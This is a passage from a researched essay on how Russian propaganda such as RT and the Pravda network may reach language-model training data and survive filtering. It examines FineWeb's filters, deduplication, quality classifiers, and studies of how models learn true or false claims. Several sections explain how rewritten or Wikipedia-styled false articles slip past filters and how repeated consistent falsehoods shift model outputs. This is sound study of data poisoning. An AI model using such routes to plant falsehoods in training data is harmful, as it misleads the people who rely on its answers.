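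The Pravda network's country sites are too recent to account for any of the 880,000 documents from 2020. Viginum's report (2024) on the network says that its German site, pravda-de.com, published its first article in June 2023. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* dates the first country sites, aimed at Poland, Germany and France, to that summer. In Viginum's second report (2024), 2013 is the year by which the founder of TigerWeb, the Crimean company that helped create the network, was already building news sites. Some early matches could therefore come from older sites by the same people.

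The languages are even harder to explain. Ukrainian makes up 34.1% of the matches and Slovak 33.6%. Polish and French, two of the first three languages one would expect, aren't in his top five. But "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and newspapers have used the name for more than a century. Ukrainska Pravda is a prominent independent Ukrainian news site, and Pravda is a national daily in Slovakia. Both have published online for many years, and neither belongs to the network. If their domains were among the 306, they would explain both the early dates and the two dominant languages. NewsGuard similarly warns against confusing the network with Pravda.ru, a separately owned pro-Kremlin site.

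This remains an inference until someone checks the 306 domains for the two newspapers. DFRLab found only 37 pages from the network's English site in Common Crawl by November 2024, which makes two million pages in other languages look doubtful. That count doesn't settle the question, though, because Brandizzi left English out.

Brandizzi's own analysis of the text also suggests that far fewer of the documents are propaganda. He used a model to compare them with phrases such as "NATO aggression" and "staged massacre", and he reports in a footnote that about 2.68% of the matches could be classified as "hardcore propaganda". For 2024, that would be around 53,000 documents instead of nearly two million. Even that may be too high, because an honest report about Russian claims of a staged massacre uses much the same words.

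The same doubt applies to Brandizzi's check of Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company NVIDIA. He found 6,920 matching documents in the part NVIDIA rates as low quality, or 2 per million, and 21,998 in the high-quality part, or 30 per million. He takes this as a sign that quality filters are poor at detecting subtle propaganda. But if many of the matches are ordinary newspaper articles, their high ratings were correct. Someone would have to read a sample of the 21,998 documents to tell which explanation is correct.

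### Why the share within a topic matters more

A model's answer about a naval clash depends mainly on its training text about that clash and similar events. But when a researcher says that a source makes up 0.2% of a corpus, the total includes pages on unrelated subjects such as gardening. If 1,000 pages in a corpus of two billion contain a false claim, they make up 0.00005% of the corpus. They make up 0.1% of the pages on their subject if a million others discuss it accurately, but two-thirds if only 500 others do.

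The second case is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that unreliable ones dominate. DFRLab's example is the story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Few outlets outside Russia covered the subject, so DFRLab expects articles like RT's to have an outsized effect on a model trained on them. RT's share of the whole corpus does not measure this effect.

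The balance between sources also varies by language, even for a single event. Li and colleagues compared how many factual statements about the 2018 Kerch Strait incident came from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media. Ukrainian outlets supplied 17.6% of the statements in English and 48% in Russian and Ukrainian, mostly because the English sample has 215,984 Russian articles and only 4,066 Ukrainian ones. These percentages exclude Reuters, the BBC and every other outlet that covered the incident, so a model's English training text would be more balanced than 17.6% suggests. A language with little independent journalism would have less of this other coverage to offset the imbalance.

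Contested politics is also a small part of any corpus. Ceron and colleagues had a language model classify at least 200,000 documents from each of four pretraining corpora, and it labelled only about 4% to 7% of them as leaning left or right. If 5% of a corpus were partisan text, a group of outlets that supplied 0.2% of the corpus and wrote only about contested politics could make up 4% of that partisan text.

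The 4% to 7% estimate is uncertain because the classifier sometimes labels neutral text as partisan. In a test on news articles that human experts had rated neutral, it labelled 14.1% as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. It must make fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages, or it would have labelled far more of them as partisan, but some of the documents it did label that way are probably neutral. The study also found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by between 2.3 and 3.1 to one in these corpora. Classification errors could account for part of that imbalance, because the classifier mislabelled neutral articles as left-leaning 2.6 times as often as right-leaning.

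Publisher opt-outs can also change the balance of sources on a recent topic without much change in the controlled outlets' overall share. In 2013 there were about three pages from independent state media for every two from controlled state media. By 2025 there was one independent page for every sixteen controlled ones. Private newspapers and news agencies could still fill the gap left by public broadcasters if the crawl includes their reports.

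## What data filters remove and what they let through

Before training a model, developers discard much of what Common Crawl collects. Their filters remove pornography, gibberish, menus and repeated pages. The filters check a page's address, layout and wording, so a well-written false article can pass. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built one filtered dataset, FineWeb, from 96 crawls. Suppose those crawls include a false 700-word article about an American biological weapons laboratory in Ukraine, written like an ordinary news report.

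### Address, layout and language

The pipeline first drops pages from sites on a blocklist of adult sites. The article isn't from one of these, so it passes, as more than 100,000 RT articles did. Developers could also add unreliable news sites to the blocklist.

A program called trafilatura then extracts the main text of the page and leaves out menus and other boilerplate. It keeps the body of the article but may drop a label such as "satire" or "sponsored content" if the label is in the page header. FineWeb stores the web address separately from the text, so a model trained only on the text has no information about who published the article unless the text mentions it.

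Next, a language classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English. The pipeline keeps pages that score at least 0.65, so fluent English passes whether or not its claims are true.

The remaining rules are meant to remove pages that aren't continuous prose. Some come from earlier corpora and check things such as word count, repeated characters, placeholder text and curly brackets, which are common in computer code. Penedo and colleagues added three more, which remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. If the false article has a headline, a byline and 18 paragraphs, about 90% of its lines end in punctuation and at most 10% are short, so it passes easily. A table of a town's election results would probably fail, even if every number were correct.

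Penedo and colleagues chose these rules by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks, which test common sense and academic knowledge. Such tests cover little recent news, so a rule that removed false news reports would probably not have raised the scores much. This method therefore gave the developers little reason to look for one.

### Copies, paraphrases and translations

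Deduplication removes repeated text. FineWeb's pipeline gives each page a fingerprint, much as *RealToxicityPrompts* did, but computes it from sequences of five words. The fingerprint has 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. If two pages have a similarity of s, meaning that they share that fraction of all their sequences, each number matches with probability s. The pipeline treats the pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group:

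chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance of detecting a copy is 98.8% at a similarity of 0.85 and 56% at 0.7. An exact copy of the false article never gets through, but a light rewrite usually does. The article has 696 five-word sequences, and changing one word breaks up to five of them. If someone changes 40 words spread through the text, the two versions share 496 sequences out of a combined 896, so their similarity is 0.55 and the chance of detection is about 12%. A translation shares no sequences with the original, and it would go into another language's corpus anyway.

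Deduplication can reduce honest reporting more than propaganda. When 300 newspapers carry an Associated Press report word for word, deduplication keeps only one copy per crawl, but it may keep most versions of a false story that someone has rewritten 300 times with an AI tool.

The pipeline keeps one copy of a duplicated article, chosen at random. If rt.com and 19 other sites carry the same article, there is a 95% chance that the copy in the corpus has another site's address. Anyone counting rt.com pages would then miss it.

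FineWeb's developers left duplicates between crawls in place. They had first tried removing them across all 96 crawls, working backwards from the newest, but this deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. A model they trained on the text that remained from a 2013 crawl did worse than one trained on text deleted from it. The remaining text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls.

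A false article that stays online can reappear in the same way. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 state media articles whose URLs appeared more than once. The copies were identical in 59% of cases and otherwise differed only slightly in headers, footers or layout. The repeats are mainly in the English corpus, but in FineWeb-2, removing repeated URLs reduced the number of state media pages only from 39 million to 37 million.

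### How a quality classifier scores a page

FineWeb's pipeline ends there, but many developers go on to rank the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small model that gives each page a score. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual method. The developer collects a reference set of good text, takes an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. An ideal classifier would give page x this score:

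s(x) = p_ref(x) ÷ (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of such a page in the reference set, and p_web(x) is its probability among ordinary web pages. A page that is three times as probable in the reference set as among ordinary web pages scores 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The developer then keeps the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10%.

The formula doesn't take into account whether the page is true, so a true article and a false one on the same subject and in the same style get about the same score. Falsehood could lower the score only indirectly, for example if hoaxes used more exclamation marks than the reference text. After training models on text selected this way, Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that the score measures something close to similarity of style or subject.

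Penedo and colleagues used a different kind of classifier to make FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb with 1.3 trillion tokens. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a smaller model to imitate the scores, and kept the pages that the smaller model scored 3 or higher. They told Llama to give a page points for covering school subjects, for being coherent and clearly written, and for suiting young pupils. None of the criteria mentions accuracy. Llama may still have marked pages down for falsehoods it recognised, but the smaller model can only imitate this from patterns in the text.

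Another common classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM. It scores a page by its individual words and pairs of neighbouring words. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's reference set consists of AI-generated instructions with answers, and popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

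Few news reports look like either. For *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), researchers built a classifier with the same recipe and examined the pages with extreme scores. The classifier gave many well-formed, news-like texts a 0% probability of being high quality and many nonsensical texts a 100% probability. The researchers don't give an overall error rate. If this pattern is general, the classifier would give low scores to both the false article and an accurate report of the same events.

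The two classifiers select very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper on an NVIDIA corpus, compares them on a 2021 crawl. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated high quality, only 10% got that rating from both. NVIDIA's developers combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own. The combination rated 25% of the text high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, so a page that one classifier rejects can still be selected by another.

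Strict filtering also makes the surviving pages a larger share of the corpus. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, calculates this effect for test questions that have leaked onto the web. DCLM's classifier tends to rank them highly. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, the leaked questions become about 20 times as common in the training text. The same would happen to a false claim written as a question and answer if the classifier ranked it as highly.

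### Do the scores track factual reliability?

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether an older filter scores reliable news higher than unreliable news. They rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the reference set. They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.085), and a test with this many articles would have detected a large difference. The reference set may be part of the reason, since OpenWebText contains many pages from news sites of low or mixed reliability.

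The scores did vary with length, subject and pronoun use. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. These patterns would favor a long, impersonal article about politics, whether or not it was true.

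Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifiers. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports the closest recent test, which is about style. A language model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the pages (7% in the paper's abstract) failed the threshold of 3 before the rewrite and passed it afterward. Two NVIDIA classifiers gave similar results.

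Some of the increase may be deserved, because a rewrite can make a cluttered page easier to follow. Most pages that failed before the rewrite still failed after it. But if the rewriting model followed its instructions, thousands of pages crossed the threshold even though their facts hadn't changed. A propagandist could easily do the same rewriting. The false news report, with an average score of only 1.19, would probably fail as it stands, but a version written as an encyclopedia entry on the history of biological research in Ukraine would have a better chance.

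The classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested can miss much of a long page because their underlying model processes at most 512 tokens at a time, or somewhat under 400 words. Unless the developer splits a 700-word article and scores each piece, a false claim near the end won't affect the score.

Much of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter comes from the topics and formats it favors. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus by topic and format and worked out what mixture the filter would produce. Training models on pages drawn in the same proportions, without using the filter to choose individual pages, gave up to 84% of the filter's improvement on benchmarks. Selecting pages by topic and format cannot separate a true news report from a false one about the same event.

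Some developers rewrite low-scoring pages instead of discarding them. NVIDIA's developers used a language model to do this for Nemotron-CC, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the new versions were accurate or faithful to the originals. Models trained on a mixture that included rewritten pages did better on average across ten benchmarks (54.0 against 52.5) but slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (47.1 against 48.2). The developers suggest that misinformation introduced by the rewriting may explain such drops. Rewriting can also make an existing falsehood sound more authoritative, because NVIDIA's method, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz describe it, paraphrases pages in the style of Wikipedia.

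### What developers say about their filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight strategies developers use to remove harmful text. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each one to the false article.

| Strategy | Example | Likely result for the false article |
|---|---|---|
| Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT | Excluded, along with other web news |
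| Choose pages by a signal such as Reddit votes | OpenWebText | Included if enough Reddit users liked it |
| Keep pages that resemble reference text | GPT-3 | Depends on style and subject |
| Remove toxic text with a classifier | Dolma | Passes if the language is polite |
| Remove text with rules or lists of banned words | C4 | Passes unless it contains a listed word |
| Block listed websites | RefinedWeb | Passes unless its site is on the list |
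| Involve people in choosing or checking data | ROOTS | Depends on their choices |
| Apply the developer's own safety policy | Gemini | Unknown |

Stranisci and Hardmeier do not describe any of these strategies as aimed at misinformation. This is only weak evidence that developers ignore misinformation, because the survey was about harm to groups that face discrimination. Its search terms were "data", "filter", "quality", "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype", so it could have missed a passage about false news.

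They also tried seven filters on Common Crawl pages from August 2024 and measured what share of sentences mentioning well-known people each one removed. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. A quality filter that used Wikipedia as its reference removed 11% to 17%, depending on the gender and origin of the people mentioned, and one that used OpenWebText-style pages removed 33% to 45%. The choice of reference text can therefore affect political news much more than a toxicity filter does.

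Developers now disclose less about their filters than they used to. Google released C4 in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so outsiders could see what the filters had removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers no longer publish their filtering code or its results, and that recent reports describe the filters only in general terms. For example, Google's report on its Gemma models mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but doesn't explain how they work. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't describe any filtering for harm.

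The model reports in the survey date from 2024 or earlier, and some developers have published more detail since then. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a process much like FineWeb-Edu's. The developers divided web text into mathematics, code, science and technology, other English, and other languages. Language models scored thousands of sample pages in each category from 0 to 4, and the developers trained quality classifiers for the English and technical text. It is much less clear how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now treat unreliable news sites. An outsider can't tell from their reports in the survey whether a site like RT was in the training data, and the companies' practices may have changed since.

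## How training on contradictory text produces true or false answers

Suppose the false article about an American weapons laboratory in Ukraine survives the filters, along with many pages that contradict it. The training program scores the model's next-token predictions on all of these pages with the same formula:

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position t, given the earlier ones. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one assigned 0.1 adds 2.3. Training lowers the average over all T tokens, whether or not the text is true.

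Suppose 1,000 training documents contain the phrase "the laboratories in Ukraine work on", and the next word is "weapons" in 700 of them and "diseases" in 300. If the model gives "weapons" a probability of p and "diseases" a probability of 1 − p, its average loss on that word is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7, the share of documents that say "weapons". A model that gave the true word, "diseases", a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 3.23, and further training on these documents would raise the probability of "weapons" again.

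Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also treat pretraining as fitting a probability distribution to text, which inevitably contains errors and half-truths. They show that a model fitted this way should make mistakes even if every training document is correct. For instance, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, because birthdays follow no pattern.

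### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes between falsehoods a model learns from its training text and mistakes it makes on its own. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. It also said that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which is a popular myth. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. A model that imitates the text better will get the multiplication right but is more likely to repeat the myth.

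TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to draw out such falsehoods, covering 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracies. In 2021 the best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. GPT-3 was wrong less often on ordinary questions than these scores suggest, because 437 of the 817 questions were those left after the researchers discarded any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

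Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one open family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. This pattern would be expected if larger models imitate web text more accurately, but the wording of the questions could also have caused the errors. To check, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the wording probably wasn't the main cause.

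The trend with size has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that the best one they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level on a new two-choice version of the test. They credit post-training with much of the improvement, since pretrained models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. But pretrained models had also begun to improve with size. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 of them and found that truthfulness fell as reasoning improved in small models, while the two rose together above about 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That threshold is uncertain, with a range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and carefully selected training data lowered it.

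Recent scores on the benchmark are hard to interpret because a high score may partly reflect the style of the answers. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) reports 81.57 for a model with 35 billion parameters, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) shows that a simple classifier using six surface features, such as length and hedging, can pick the true answer in the two-choice version 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. The paper found that the most useful clue is negation, as 25% of the true answers open with a word like "no", compared with 6% of the false ones.

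### Why scattered errors lose

Pretrained models get much right, even if pretraining only teaches them to imitate their documents. This is partly because correct accounts agree with each other, while mistakes usually differ.

Russia detained 24 Ukrainian sailors in the Kerch Strait incident. Suppose 1,000 training documents give a number, 500 of them say 24, and the other 500 contain careless errors spread evenly over ten wrong numbers. A model that matches these frequencies gives 24 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong number 0.05. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it outputs 24 every time, even though half of these documents are wrong. It would still output 24 if only 100 documents gave that number, because each wrong number would then appear in 90.

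This advantage disappears if all the wrong documents give the same number. With 500 true documents and 500 false ones, the two answers are equally likely, and one more false document makes the false answer more likely. In both cases the model reproduces how often each answer appears, regardless of whether it is true. When the errors are scattered, the true answer is the most likely one only because no single wrong number appears as often. A chatbot that picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would be wrong half the time whether the errors were scattered or not.

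### A test with wrong algebra

Researchers often test whether a model prefers the truth by comparing the probability it gives a correct answer with the probability it gives one false answer. A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text passes this test whenever errors can take several forms. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether any preference for the truth remains once this effect is removed.

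He generated 5,000 mathematics problems (arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation) and put each one in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. Take the problem of simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which comes to 2x + 15. In one corpus the false solution contained a random slip and might end in 2x + 11. In another, the false solutions followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5. Krestnikov then trained small models from scratch on each corpus and calculated the correct answer's share of the probability:

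share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over every false answer the error generator could produce)

Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so a model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 0.5, however many false answers are possible. The random corpus had an average of 12 possible false answers per problem. The table compares the share with the usual pairwise test. The last column uses only problems whose correct and false solutions are the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

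| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer's share | Random errors: pairwise test | Consistent false rule: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

When the errors are random, the 86-million-parameter model gives the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, a real preference but far smaller than the pairwise test suggests. When the errors follow the consistent false rule, there is no preference at any size. The smallest models have low shares in the random column because they put some probability on answers that never appeared in training, not because they favour errors. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions gave them just 64.1%. With a second corpus, in which each problem had either a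 correct or a false solution, the largest model gave the correct answer 59.4%, and the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

The preference also held when Krestnikov added more random errors. With four false solutions for every correct one, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1% of the time.

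When the models wrote solutions to 500 test problems, always choosing the most probable next token, random errors in training reduced accuracy less than consistent false rules did. The largest models got 52.8% right after training with random errors and 35.5% with false rules. The gap was already 15 points at 12 million parameters, although the share showed no preference for correct answers at that size. This could be because random errors split the probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most probable one even with less than half of the total.

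### Two controls that undid the compression explanation

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model with a lower loss can store its training text in fewer bits. One correct rule of algebra covers thousands of problems, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so training might favour the correct rule because it takes fewer bits to store. The longer a false rule takes to describe, the more strongly the model should then favour the true one. Krestnikov ran two experiments to confirm this and now reports both as negative controls.

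In one experiment, each error came from a false rule picked at random from a set. Increasing the set from one rule to two raised the model's score on the pairwise test from 47.0% to 79.1%, which the first version of the paper presented as its main evidence for compression. But the correct answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule split the probability assigned to false answers between two answers and shifted none of it to the correct one.

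The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication that added an offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Longer tables take more bits to store. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share of the probability rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew when compared only with the one false answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with all the false answers the table could produce. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread the probability they gave to false answers across the table's entries.

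The one-number version is also the exception to the finding about consistent rules, because the correct answer beat it at every size. That rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested any explanation for the difference.

A further experiment suggests that the predictability of false answers matters. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems with about 17 possible false answers each. When the false answer in the corpus was chosen at random, the models gave the correct one 55% to 57% of the probability. When a digit in the problem determined the false answer, so the models could learn to predict it, the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct answer still had about twice the probability of the particular false answer the corpus used, and the drop could reflect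 weaker arithmetic, so this doesn't establish that the models came to prefer the falsehood.

These models differ greatly from a commercial chatbot. The largest has 3.08 billion parameters, none had post-training, and nearly all of the evidence comes from formal mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. He also tested ordinary text by consistently replacing names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. A consistent falsehood was again no harder to learn than the truth, but these models, too, had no other training text.

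### From algebra to propaganda

Krestnikov did not test real propaganda, so applying his results to it is an inference. A state news agency's story that appears in the same form on RT, the Pravda sites and partner newspapers resembles the consistent false rule more than it resembles random slips. If the comparison holds, pretraining alone does little to filter out the story, and the result depends mainly on how many documents carry each version. Krestnikov's smallest models favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. In a data void like the one on Ukrainian laboratories, propaganda could make up a similar majority of the documents, but only experiments that plant known numbers of false documents in realistic text can show how large a majority is needed for a model to favour the false version.

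Propaganda sometimes contradicts itself. After a missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian officials and state media first suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet was responsible and later blamed a Ukrainian missile. Contradictory stories like these may confuse human readers, but in training data they split the probability a model assigns to false answers, so the accurate account has a better chance of being the model's most likely answer. Disagreement among honest reports can likewise make the true answer less likely to come first, as when early reports of a disaster give different death tolls.

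Real events also leave traces in many other documents. A false story about a naval clash may conflict with ship records, court rulings and maps, whereas the false algebra in Krestnikov's main corpora conflicted only with the correct solutions. In one variant he tied the false rules to checks from other areas of mathematics, and models then favoured the correct answer in 60.5% to 70.9% of pairs. This is weak evidence, because he measured it only with the pairwise test, but it suggests that a falsehood is harder to learn if it conflicts with the rest of the corpus. Models would then be better protected against falsehoods on well-documented subjects than on obscure ones.

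Models may also be more likely to learn propaganda's claims when they are written in a formal style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them, with equal numbers of texts on each side. After training on these texts, the open model LLaMA 2 7B gave the newspaper-style version of a fact a higher probability than the social media version 60.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It also favoured well-spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. Larger models in another family had a stronger preference for newspaper style. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that models learn which features usually appear in text that agrees with the rest of the data. An RT article written like a wire report could therefore have an advantage over an eyewitness's post that contradicts it, but not over a Reuters report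 in the same style. However, the experiment used no propaganda, and the training data contained nothing else about the invented people.

### The persona hypothesis

The model predicts each token from the text before it, so its output depends on the context as well as on how often a claim appears across the whole corpus. After a paragraph that reads like a conspiracy site, the most likely next sentence is another conspiracy claim, even if most documents in the corpus reject that claim.

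*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how models tell truth from falsehood without labels. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the conspiracy site InfoWars both write about Covid vaccines, in different styles and with different claims. Sources that are usually right tend to share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can lower its loss by grouping similar sources into what the paper calls personas, inferring from the context which persona a writer belongs to, and continuing the text as that group would.

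They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using the model's internal activity after it had processed the question but before it answered. The classifier's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was about 65%. They then trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164, which concerned unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 74% of its answers truthful, up from 39% before the training. When they trained it on false answers instead, the figure was 10%. Training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

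The improvement may have come from the model learning to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often correct in TruthfulQA, rather than learning anything about truthful writers. On 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers clearly lowered it, to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that an untruthful habit carries over to new material than that a truthful one does.

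Their second experiment controlled the training data completely by training small models on equations, each labelled with an invented author, in which every symbol had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. When a symbol had never appeared with a given author in training, the model gave true answers if that author was reliable and false ones if the author was unreliable. In another corpus, the main authors were each right about different symbols. No clear pattern emerged, and the model gave false answers even for the most reliable author. In the corpus with consistent authors, classifiers could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whoever the author was. This suggests that the model had learned both answers and that the author determined which one it gave.

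If large models work the same way, one trained on both RT's account of the Kerch Strait incident and independent accounts could learn both versions and might give RT's only when a question sounds like RT. Post-training might then only change which version it gives by default. This is again an inference, because the experiment gave each author a label, while web articles often lack them, and models may or may not learn which publishers are reliable.

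In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed stylistic clues by training tiny models on pairs of simple statements that were either both correct or both random. The models first memorised the correct facts. Only much later did they learn to detect when the first statement was false and become less confident that the second would be true. False context also affected Llama 3 8B, a model trained on real text. Its probability of giving the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences about the languages people speak than after two true ones. A user who builds a false premise into a question could have a similar effect.

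Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real news is weaker. In 2,913 articles, pairs of events labelled "certain-false" occurred about twice as often as expected by chance. But an event gets this label when the article presents it as not having happened, so an accurate report that two attacks did not take place would count as two falsehoods.

In these experiments, "true" means the most common version in the training data for a given subject. On a well-covered subject, that version is usually accurate. Where most of the documents repeat a propaganda claim, the same mechanism could lead a model to treat the accurate report as false. Joshi and colleagues expect models to fail in contexts where the training data contains no true statements at all.

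## Whether models learn which sources to trust

RT has falsely reported that there were American weapons laboratories in Ukraine. A model could learn that RT made this claim without learning to state it as fact. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues describes something similar for groups of similar writers. To learn this about a particular outlet, a model needs more information from its training text.

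### What the text would have to show

In the earlier example, 1,000 documents continue "the laboratories in Ukraine work on" with "weapons" 700 times and "diseases" 300 times. A model that cannot tell these documents apart has an average loss of at least 0.61 on that word. If every document instead opens with the name of its website, and one group of sites always writes "weapons" while another always writes "diseases", a model that uses the names can give the correct next word a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. Training then rewards the model for keeping the two versions apart, but not for preferring the true one. The names also don't determine what the model should answer when a user's question mentions no website.

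A model predicts each word only from earlier text, so the source's name, or some other clue to the source, has to come before the claim. The clue also has to recur in many documents. To learn that a source is often wrong, rather than just different, the model needs other documents that contradict it.

Ordinary training data rarely meets these conditions. A model trained on FineWeb, for example, normally gets the text without the web address. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, point out that models trained this way have to separate sources mainly by superficial differences in style. Some articles name their publisher, for example in a dateline, but many don't. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 on articles from 60 websites without the sites' names, and it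 could not identify the sites. Thirty of them had launched after the model's release, so it could not have learned about those in training, but the other thirty were well known. The model might still have recognised what type of site each one was.

Even if developers kept the web addresses, republication would make it harder for a model to learn which sources to trust. When deduplication keeps one copy of a widely reprinted RT article, the address will usually be that of a site other than RT. If all the copies remain, the model gets the same story under many site names, as if many sources agreed.

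### Experiments with labelled sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the people's names with random aliases. Some training documents were questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Others were statements of whom an alias stood for, for example that xyz was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random six-character tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements with the other never did, so the tags worked like the names of a reliable and an unreliable website.

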